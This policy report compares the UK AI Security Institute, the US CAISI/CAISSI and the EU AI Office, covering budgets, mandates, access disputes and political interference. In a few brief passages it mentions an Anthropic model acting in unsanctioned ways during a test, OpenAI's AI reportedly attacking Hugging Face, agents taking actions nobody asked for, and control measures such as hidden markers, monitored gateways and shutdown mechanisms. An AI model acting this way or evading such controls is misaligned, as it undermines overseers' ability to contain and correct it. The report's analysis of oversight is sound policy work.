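The four security lines at the top total £415 million. The biosecurity money consists of £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing treatments. The vulnerability centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend British networks, and £25 million of its money will go to a challenge fund for British firms.

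Two lines support British AI companies directly. The Sovereign AI Fund buys stakes in them, and the procurement scheme pays them to solve problems in health care and AI security. The chip academy will train designers. The Pathfinder Fund will pay for AI projects across government, and the local partnerships will help councils and small businesses in three parts of Yorkshire use AI. The AI Economics Institute will study AI's effects on jobs and growth. A new cyber security training centre in Manchester appears in both lists without an amount.

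The figures for the procurement scheme differ by £20 million, and £80 million is the better figure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget promised an additional £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which equals £60 million for the fund plus £80 million for procurement. If the extra £20 million were for the chip academy, the whole package would come to only about £680 million, but Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported a total of more than £700 million on the day. The Treasury's earlier list, without the Pathfinder Fund or the extra procurement money, adds up to £621 million, which explains why techUK's chief executive had welcomed a package of "£600m+" before the Budget.

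The government's planned annual spending is harder to work out because the Treasury gave a time period for only one item in its list, the AI Economics Institute's £23 million, which covers three years. It gave no period for the money going to AISI, biosecurity, the cyber programmes, Sovereign AI or the other items.

How quickly the government spends the new £120 million makes a big difference to AISI. DSIT had already planned to give AISI £60 million a year until March 2030. If the government spreads the new money evenly over the last three of those years, AISI will have £100 million in each of them. If it spends everything in one year, AISI will have £180 million that year and then drop back to £60 million, which would be a poor basis for hiring researchers. If all the money arrives by March 2030, at whatever pace, AISI's four-year total will rise by half, from £240 million to £360 million.

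The Treasury calls the money "additional", but it will be additional only if the Cabinet Office continues the £60 million a year that DSIT had planned. A transfer between departments makes that sum easier to cut, because the old department's budget line disappears. The next published spending plans should show whether it has been cut, if they list AISI separately.

techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission, and described the institute as one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally. Its support for an increase weakens the argument that businesses will not defend a small safety budget. That support may have come more easily because AISI can't regulate techUK's members.

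### Seventeen per cent or fifty-nine

Koopman's report described the package as money for AI safety and British technology firms. The share that counts as safety spending depends on the definition. AISI's £120 million is about 17% of the £701 million total, roughly half the one-third share of research spending that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2023. All four security lines together make up about 59%, far above the proposed share.

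The narrower figure is closer to what AI safety usually means. The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre use AI to protect computers, and Britain would want that protection even if every attacker were human. Much of the biosecurity money is similar, since a lab that detects new pathogens is useful wherever they come from. These programmes could still reduce harm from AI. If someone uses a model to make a virus, early detection may save more lives than another test of the model. Counting AISI and biosecurity together gives about 41%.

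Some of the industrial money could also pay for safety work, because the procurement scheme covers AI security, assurance (independent checks that an AI system works as its seller claims) and safe adoption. Professional Security also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases where AI agents go rogue. The unit is closer to AISI's work than the Cyber Shield is. If its £40 million comes on top of the £701 million, AISI and the unit together would have about 22% of the resulting £741 million.

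A government can choose whichever share suits its argument. When Burnham later wanted to show how seriously he took AI risks, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cited £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. At most about a quarter of that can be the new money for AISI.

All these percentages also leave out growth spending outside the package. Before the Budget, LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that Healey was expected to promise an extra £20.4 billion to two state-owned investors, the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund. Most of that may be unrelated to AI, but if even 5% went to AI, it would add more than £1 billion and reduce AISI's share of the combined total to 7%.

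### The companies' £200 million in credits

OpenAI and Anthropic will support the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid allowances for using a company's AI models. The lab cannot use the credits to pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value, since the price of using a model normally includes a profit. LBC described the lab as backed by up to £200 million from the two companies and £100 million from the government, which makes the companies' share sound larger than it probably is. Google DeepMind and the British firm Basecamp Research are also partners.

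The credits create a possible conflict of interest because the government is accepting a gift from companies whose models it tests. AISI does not receive the credits, but a minister who needs them has a reason to delay an awkward AISI report about either company, or to be cautious about new rules for both. The government's dependence could grow if the lab's scientists design their software around these models, because doing without them would then be expensive once the credits run out.

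However, a biosecurity lab without access to the best models would be less able to keep up with attackers who have it. Having two rival suppliers and a partnership with a third company makes the lab less dependent on any one of them. AISI already relies on the same companies for voluntary access, so the credits may add little to the pressure on it.

The government had recently treated another Anthropic connection much more strictly. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the government, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. Officials learned on 31 July that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. They let him stay as chair on the condition that he kept out of decisions that could benefit the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety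 and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage this way.

Clifford resigned two days after her letter but agreed to stay until November while the government looked for a successor. The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to Onwurah setting out stronger rules for that period. ARIA was not allowed to agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

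A ban on partnerships makes no sense for a lab that is a partnership, but the other rules would be easy to adapt. The government could publish the terms of the credits, keep AISI's staff out of the negotiations, and promise that the credits will not let either company see or influence a test result. The Treasury presented the credits as a vote of confidence in British talent, which is a reason to welcome them but does not prevent their side effects.

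### The model that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had shown in September how much AISI depends on AI companies for access to their models. On 1 September it released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. The following week the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let AISI test the model before release, although similar American organisations had access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

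In the official reply, a spokesperson for the Cabinet Office, AISI's new parent department, said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. The statement did not mention Mythos 5.1. Burnham was no more direct when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him about the report in the Commons. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but said it might also provide solutions and that he had given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table.

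Officials were more worried in private. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, quotes a government source who said national security officials feared a trend of AISI losing access to the most advanced models. Some in Whitehall suspected the American government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said the week before that it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

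Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after one of its models behaved in unsanctioned ways during an AISI test, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The pause is another possible explanation, but it would not explain why American organisations got the model. American restrictions are not a full explanation either, since Anthropic had let AISI test the earlier Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could otherwise use it.

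The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* raised the possibility that the decision was a one-off and suggested waiting for the next launch. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) had reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. The White House had asked for American testing to come first. This made a deliberate policy more likely, one that AISI and Anthropic could not settle between themselves.

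A bigger budget or a different parent department would not have helped. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights quoted by The Next Web, said that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. But a British law might not have worked in this case, because Anthropic could have obeyed it by not releasing the model in Britain.

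Britain may also avoid demanding mandatory tests for fear of losing the voluntary ones. In September more than 20 countries backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, but Britain had not signed it. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, thought this was partly because AISI's special access to American models made the government want to keep its policy close to Washington's. He still saw no obstacle to signing, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. In a letter to a Commons committee chair later that month, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

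### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they thought this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Their central judgement, about which they described themselves as "highly uncertain", was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

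They also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, they added in the letter that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, so evaluators might not be able to give a warning in time.

Some of the concern came from AISI's own measurements. By February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling in under five months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found even faster improvement in the strongest models since then. These results are about hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

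Burnham read the central judgement, including the part about uncertainty, aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He announced a new AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair. He also promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and invited other countries to use the institute's expertise.

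AISI was not the only cause of this, though its influence looks large for an institute that four months earlier had belonged to a department that was being abolished. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He had also telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on AISI's letter. He would probably have listened to AISI wherever it sat in government. AISI's predecessor also had direct access to the Prime Minister while it was part of DSIT.

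The influence also had limits. Burnham asked companies to be open about their work and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they could refuse both. The cyber security bill he promised to pass covers essential services, data centres and their suppliers, and would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

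AISI may lose some of its independence in its new position. Burnham asked for the letter's publication on the day he appeared before the committee, and it supported the case he was making there. This does not make the letter wrong, and it was careful about uncertainty. But a welcome letter is weak evidence of how free AISI is. A better test would be a finding that Burnham disliked, such as a report that an AI tool he wanted every civil servant to use was unsafe, or that a danger he had described to the G20 was smaller than he claimed. Foreign governments that accept his offer of AISI's help may also doubt its independence, since it is drafting standards for a British diplomatic campaign while examining models for them.

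AISI's position also depends heavily on one politician. Burnham moved it by announcement, and a successor with other interests could move it again the same way. A minister in a larger department might have paid it less attention, but would have had less reason to tie its work to a personal project.

The new committee also has a dual mandate, to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. Downing Street's announcement names no members apart from the chair. Cabinet committees consist of ministers, so AISI's directors would attend only by invitation. Narayan is the minister best placed to speak for them when they are absent, but also has a post in the department that funds the AI industry.

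## United States: a testing centre inside a standards agency

The American centre has had three names since 2023 but has always been part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST was founded in 1901 and keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks. Many people also credit it with the standards behind American data encryption, mobile phones and the internet, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

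In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and within days the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. Congress passed no law to create the institute, so the department set it up inside NIST using the agency's existing powers. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and it received its first $10 million in March, according to the EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. A consortium of companies, universities and other organisations started alongside the institute to advise on measuring AI safety. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST published no records of its meetings or results, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

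Creating the institute without a statute saved time but left it exposed to the next administration. The Republican platform for the 2024 election promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. The institute remained in place after the repeal, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by announcement, much as Peter Kyle had renamed the British institute four months earlier.

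### How the mandate changed in June 2025

The Commerce Department's first announcement, in November 2023, gave the institute work on standards, on AI-generated content and on testing. It took on cooperation with other agencies and countries during 2024. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for CAISI, which compare with the earlier ones as follows:

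| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines for measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Testing | Test environments for emerging risks and known impacts; voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests of national security risks, especially "demonstrable" ones such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons |
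| Foreign AI | Not a separate task | Tests of adversaries' systems for capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence; assessments of their adoption and of international competition |
| Other agencies | A testing taskforce with defence, energy and other departments | Joint evaluation work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Cooperation with other safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology; ensuring American dominance of international standards |

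The core of the testing work continued. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers, though it renegotiated earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new list omits the authentication of AI-generated content and does not use the word "safety".

The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks could have excluded the danger that people lose control of AI, which was mostly a prediction in 2025. That danger became easier to demonstrate in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI had attacked the software company Hugging Face. In October 2026 the centre published guidance on agents that take significant actions nobody asked for.

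The last row of the table shows a bigger change. Lutnick said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and he made it industry's main point of contact in the government. The centre therefore has two roles that can conflict, on top of any conflicts its parent department has. If it finds a serious flaw in an American model, the same staff might later have to argue against a foreign rule that would make the developer fix it. They could do both honestly, since a rule can be clumsy even when the flaw is real, but a foreign regulator would have good reason to wonder which role took priority.

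### The name of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary. It covers websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Agencies need not correct older documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order explains the "SI" in the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but not why "innovation" now comes before "standards".

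The Associated Press used the new name in a report of 30 November that WSOC-TV carried, and the centre's official page at NIST uses it too. The renaming gave the centre no new powers. The page lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, with two changes of wording. "SI" replaces "AI", and the centre now works with "NIST staff" where the earlier list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The order may matter more later because it asks the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and changes to the existing definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers unless Congress amends the statutes. A new definition could affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards, among others.

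### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, which run from October to September. The centre also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million with the loan included. The loan explains why Transformer puts the British institute's budget at almost six times the centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at eight times.

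Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the 2026 appropriation as "up to" $10 million. That wording sets a maximum for the centre, not the minimum that a ring-fence would set, so it does more to protect the budgets of NIST's other programmes than the centre's own.

If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole $10 million would pay for 33 people for a year and leave almost nothing for computing. A loan is also a weak basis for permanent jobs, because it runs out and the borrower normally has to repay at least part of it.

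Federal spending to promote AI is on another scale:

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's appropriation | Up to $10 million a year | Fiscal years 2024 to 2026 |
| Loan to the centre | $10 million | Two years |
| Proposed ceiling in Obernolte's bill | $20 million a year | Fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| Obernolte's estimate of the need | About $100 million a year | No end date |
| Commerce Department award to SandboxAQ | $500 million | One agreement |
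| AI for science | $5 billion | Announced in July 2026 |

NIST's list of recent news includes an award to SandboxAQ, a company that develops AI and quantum technology. The award would fund the centre for fifty years at its 2026 appropriation. The $5 billion for AI in science is 500 times that appropriation. Even if the government spent the $5 billion over ten years, it would spend fifty times the centre's appropriation each year.

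As in Britain, such comparisons somewhat exaggerate the neglect, because growth programmes buy more expensive things. But cost alone is unlikely to explain why the centre's funding stayed flat. Moving 2% of the $5 billion to the centre would fund it for one year at the level Obernolte thinks it needs.

### Why Obernolte's bill authorises $20 million

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the initials CAISI. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026.

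The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation allows a programme to exist and usually indicates how much Congress may spend on it, but the money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that other committees write, normally every year. If Congress authorised $20 million but appropriated $10 million, the centre would receive $10 million. Congress can also fund a programme that has no authorising law of its own, as it has done for the centre in three appropriations.

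An authorisation still influences how much Congress later appropriates. House rules let members object when an appropriation exceeds the authorised amount, although the House can waive the rule. A low figure that lasts until 2032 could therefore limit the centre's funding long after everyone agrees it needs more. The bill would allow $120 million over six years, compared with $600 million at the level Obernolte prefers.

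Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" during the committee meeting and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer reports that a House rule prevents bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the centre. Its anonymous sources said the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered one and withdrew it. Nobody in these accounts defended the $20 million as an estimate of what the centre needed.

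Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew that amendment too. With the cap in place, the centre might use a larger budget to buy more computing power than its staff could use.

Members of both parties support the funding. In a July hearing, Obernolte said the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", and Kratsios agreed that it could benefit from more resources. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the larger amount.

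The bill is part of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted. That draft would authorise $100 million for the centre but also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats found the override too broad, and Transformer reports that it left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass some of the provisions separately. On the day it approved H.R. 9363, the science committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to establish a national computing resource for AI researchers. Having its own bill helped the safety centre in this case, because members could support it without accepting the rest of the package.

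H.R. 9363 had cleared the committee by July but not the full House. In September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, so a sponsor in the next Congress would work under new committee leaders. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that the form of the new majority's AI legislation was still unclear. Some incoming leaders were already resisting a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

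### Directors, reports and decisions in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. One can reasonably object to putting a company's former employee in charge of testing its models, but that would have been a reason not to appoint Burns at all. If the White House removed him because it disliked his former employer, that was clearly political interference.

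His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* in the Financial Express. Arvind Raman, who leads NIST, became acting director and was still doing both jobs in November. A part-time acting director is badly placed to resist pressure from the administration, which decides whether he stays and controls the larger agency he runs.

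The White House also restricted what the centre could publish. In May it told the centre to take down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order.

That order, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release. Companies may give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other partners. Officials would measure hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order forbids using it to justify mandatory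 licences. CAISI's mandate covered only unclassified evaluations, so classifying the most important tests shifted work towards the security agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

The public still cannot judge how this system works. The White House settled the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

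NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, weeks after the reported order to stop publishing, so the ban was not total. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. The centre found it about as capable overall as an American model about six months older, and about as good at hacking as one about four months older. Its safeguards let it help develop cyber-attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. It seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models of its kind, but anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can get around its safeguards.

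This assessment helps companies choose a model, and it also suits a government that wants customers to avoid Chinese ones. It would be worrying if the centre could publish the weaknesses of foreign models but not those of American ones. One report is too little to establish such a rule, though, and the centre's mandate has included testing adversaries' systems since 2025. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the centre has continued to issue guidance, including NIST's November draft on measuring how much a model helps a person do harm.

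The most substantial recent guidance covers incidents during AI training and testing. The centre published it on 16 October with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten voluntary practices, which include:

- giving an agent only the access it needs, and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway;
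- placing hidden markers in a system so that staff notice when an agent goes where it should not;
- having people and other AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them;
- preserving the evidence after an incident, and restarting agents only once the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work.

The agencies also ask companies to report incidents and near-misses to both the centre and the NSA. A standards agency does this kind of work well, but it does not replace findings about particular models, because no one can tell from good general advice which developers follow it.

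The centre also had little influence over the government's largest decisions about models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The controls barred all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality at once. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after its own talks with the administration.

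CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access. Evaluators in an advisory body should not expect to make such decisions, but if their findings barely affected a decision about a model's dangers, the government was getting little use from its tests.

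Five Democratic senators complained on 3 August that the administration's approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked it to explain its policy. Their case for a public, statutory process was partly economic, as they argued that sudden restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models.

By October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by the news site The Information. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

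Supporters of the change think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will increase secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The British institute's letter to the Prime Minister showed that a body can be close to senior politicians and still publish, though its leaders need permission to do so.

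### Commerce's growth mission and the proposals to move the centre

The Commerce Department describes its mission as creating the conditions for economic growth and opportunity. Two anonymous sources told Transformer that some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the centre out of the department because that mission could conflict with safety.

The Commerce Department's growth mission is well documented. In March 2026 the department opened a National AI Center in San Francisco to help American AI companies sell abroad. By July the center was also working to introduce them to federal agencies. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the department's chief technology officer thought the office could serve as an "evaluative front end" for federal buyers. CAISI already had an agreement with the General Services Administration,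 which buys for the government, to help evaluate AI at the procurement stage. One Commerce office could therefore recommend a product to an agency while another tested it.

NIST also does work meant to promote growth. NIST (2026) announced in August that it was joining the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI to speed up science, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. That spring, the consortium founded alongside the safety institute dropped "Safety" from its name and made innovation and adoption its focus. Its six working groups still cover subjects such as testing, risks, bias, and chemical and biological security, so its work changed less than the new name suggests.

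Members of Congress have considered several remedies. The Great American AI Act would move the centre from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department and let it license private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of whether the centre should move to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. Neither proposal would take the centre out of the department, whose mission includes promoting growth.

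Some lawmakers have therefore discussed the departments of Energy, War or State. Each would bring its own difficulties:

- **Energy** has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But it also leads the Genesis Mission, so the centre would be exchanging one growth department for another.
- **War** knows about military uses of AI, but it is a large potential customer for the models and has had its own dispute with Anthropic. It might also classify more of the results.
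- **State** could help with international agreements. It has no laboratories comparable to NIST's, and its diplomats may value good relations over blunt findings.

The events of 2026 also do not fit well with the argument about Commerce's growth mission. The department's most dramatic action on AI that year was to restrict two American models, which hurt a leading American company. Most of the reported interference with the centre came from the White House, where security officials wanted more control over testing and investors wanted less testing. A new parent department would still answer to the same White House. The growth mission does not explain the removal of Burns or the order to stop publishing, though it remains a risk, particularly in quieter times, when a minister's interest in sales may go unchallenged.

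A statute would deal with those problems more directly if it required the centre to publish its findings and protected its director from dismissal without good reason. Transformer argues that H.R. 9363 would at least make the centre harder to abolish and help it attract staff. Writing the centre's existing tasks into law would not necessarily do more than that, since a president could still leave the director's post empty and developers could still refuse a test.

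### The case for staying at NIST

Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre needed people above all. Since private companies pay testers far more, he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in government, and he acknowledged that this takes money. Moving the centre to a new parent department would not solve this recruitment problem, and the disruption could make it worse. The centre also has a good technical reputation to protect. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow their developers' intentions.

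NIST suits such people because it specialises in measuring difficult things. Recent publications apply that skill to AI, including one on the statistics of evaluating language models. NIST is also a civilian agency, which let the centre share findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this would probably end if security agencies took more control. OpenAI has called for a stronger centre with more resources, and developers may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model to a standards agency than to a regulator that could punish them. That willingness helps the centre get access, but a company's support for the centre does not prove that its tests are rigorous.

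Kratsios's position became less clear in October, when it emerged that he would be one of two White House officials supervising the centre's three senior staff. If those staff leave NIST for the White House, the centre could lose much of the benefit of being in a standards agency without Congress voting to move it.

On a more favourable view, the dual mandate saved the centre. In early 2025 the AI Safety Institute's name and its origins in Biden's AI policy made it an easy target. Lutnick could present CAISI as "pro-innovation" and useful to industry, and so keep the testing staff, the agreements with companies and the place in NIST. Transformer's sources say that testing and research have continued since the Biden years. A body devoted only to safety, with its own building and budget line, might have been easier to close.

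The timing fits this explanation, but the centre was also cheap, its tests were relevant to national security, and large AI companies wanted to keep it. The administration might have kept the testing for those reasons, whatever the centre was called. The compromise also had drawbacks, since the centre gave up part of its original subject and took on the job of defending American companies from foreign rules. By mid-2026 Transformer described it as in no danger of closing but "sidelined". The dual mandate may have helped keep the centre open without adding much to its influence.

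## European Union: one office for enforcement and innovation

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It also evaluates models and promotes the use of AI. The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. The OECD describes the office's mandate as "broader than enforcement alone". CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission made the office out of an existing directorate in its digital department, DG Connect, so the new regulators joined officials who already had other work.

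### Six units and about 145 people

The office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Two handle most of the enforcement. The Regulation and Compliance unit investigates breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Safety unit examines how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The other four cover research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for "societal good", and AI in health and life science. The office opened with five units and added the health unit later.

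The AI Office also does substantial work to promote AI. TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* lists funding for AI and robotics research and advice on access to AI factories, which give researchers and start-ups time on supercomputers. The office also supports the AI Continent action plan of April 2025, which is meant to increase growth and competitiveness, and the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which encourages smaller firms to adopt AI. One commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both enforcement and promotion. The safety unit is therefore part of a department that also has to promote growth, and its main protection is the law.

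*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that the office had 145 staff, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. These two enforcement units together made up about half of the office, and the safety unit alone about a quarter. Other 2026 counts of the safety unit differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

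The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work. If it fills them all, the two enforcement units will have 110 people, or 60% of the enlarged office. Filling them may be hard. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed the office's recruitment problems on low pay, slow procedures and pressure to hire from across the member states. The British institute, which has no law to enforce, had more than 100 technical staff by January 2026.

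### Public money and hoped-for private money

The money for supervision is small. Transformer's article puts the whole AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank that compared it with Britain's initial £100 million. The €46.5 million figure predates the office's power to fine developers. As a rough estimate, the 72 people in the two enforcement units now cost about €11 million a year, assuming €150,000 each and excluding computing and outside help.

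The office does not have to do every evaluation itself, because it can appoint independent experts and draw on a Scientific Panel of 60. But Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. He also cites a report in which the campaign group Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even with the 38 new posts, the two enforcement units would be 50 short of that number.

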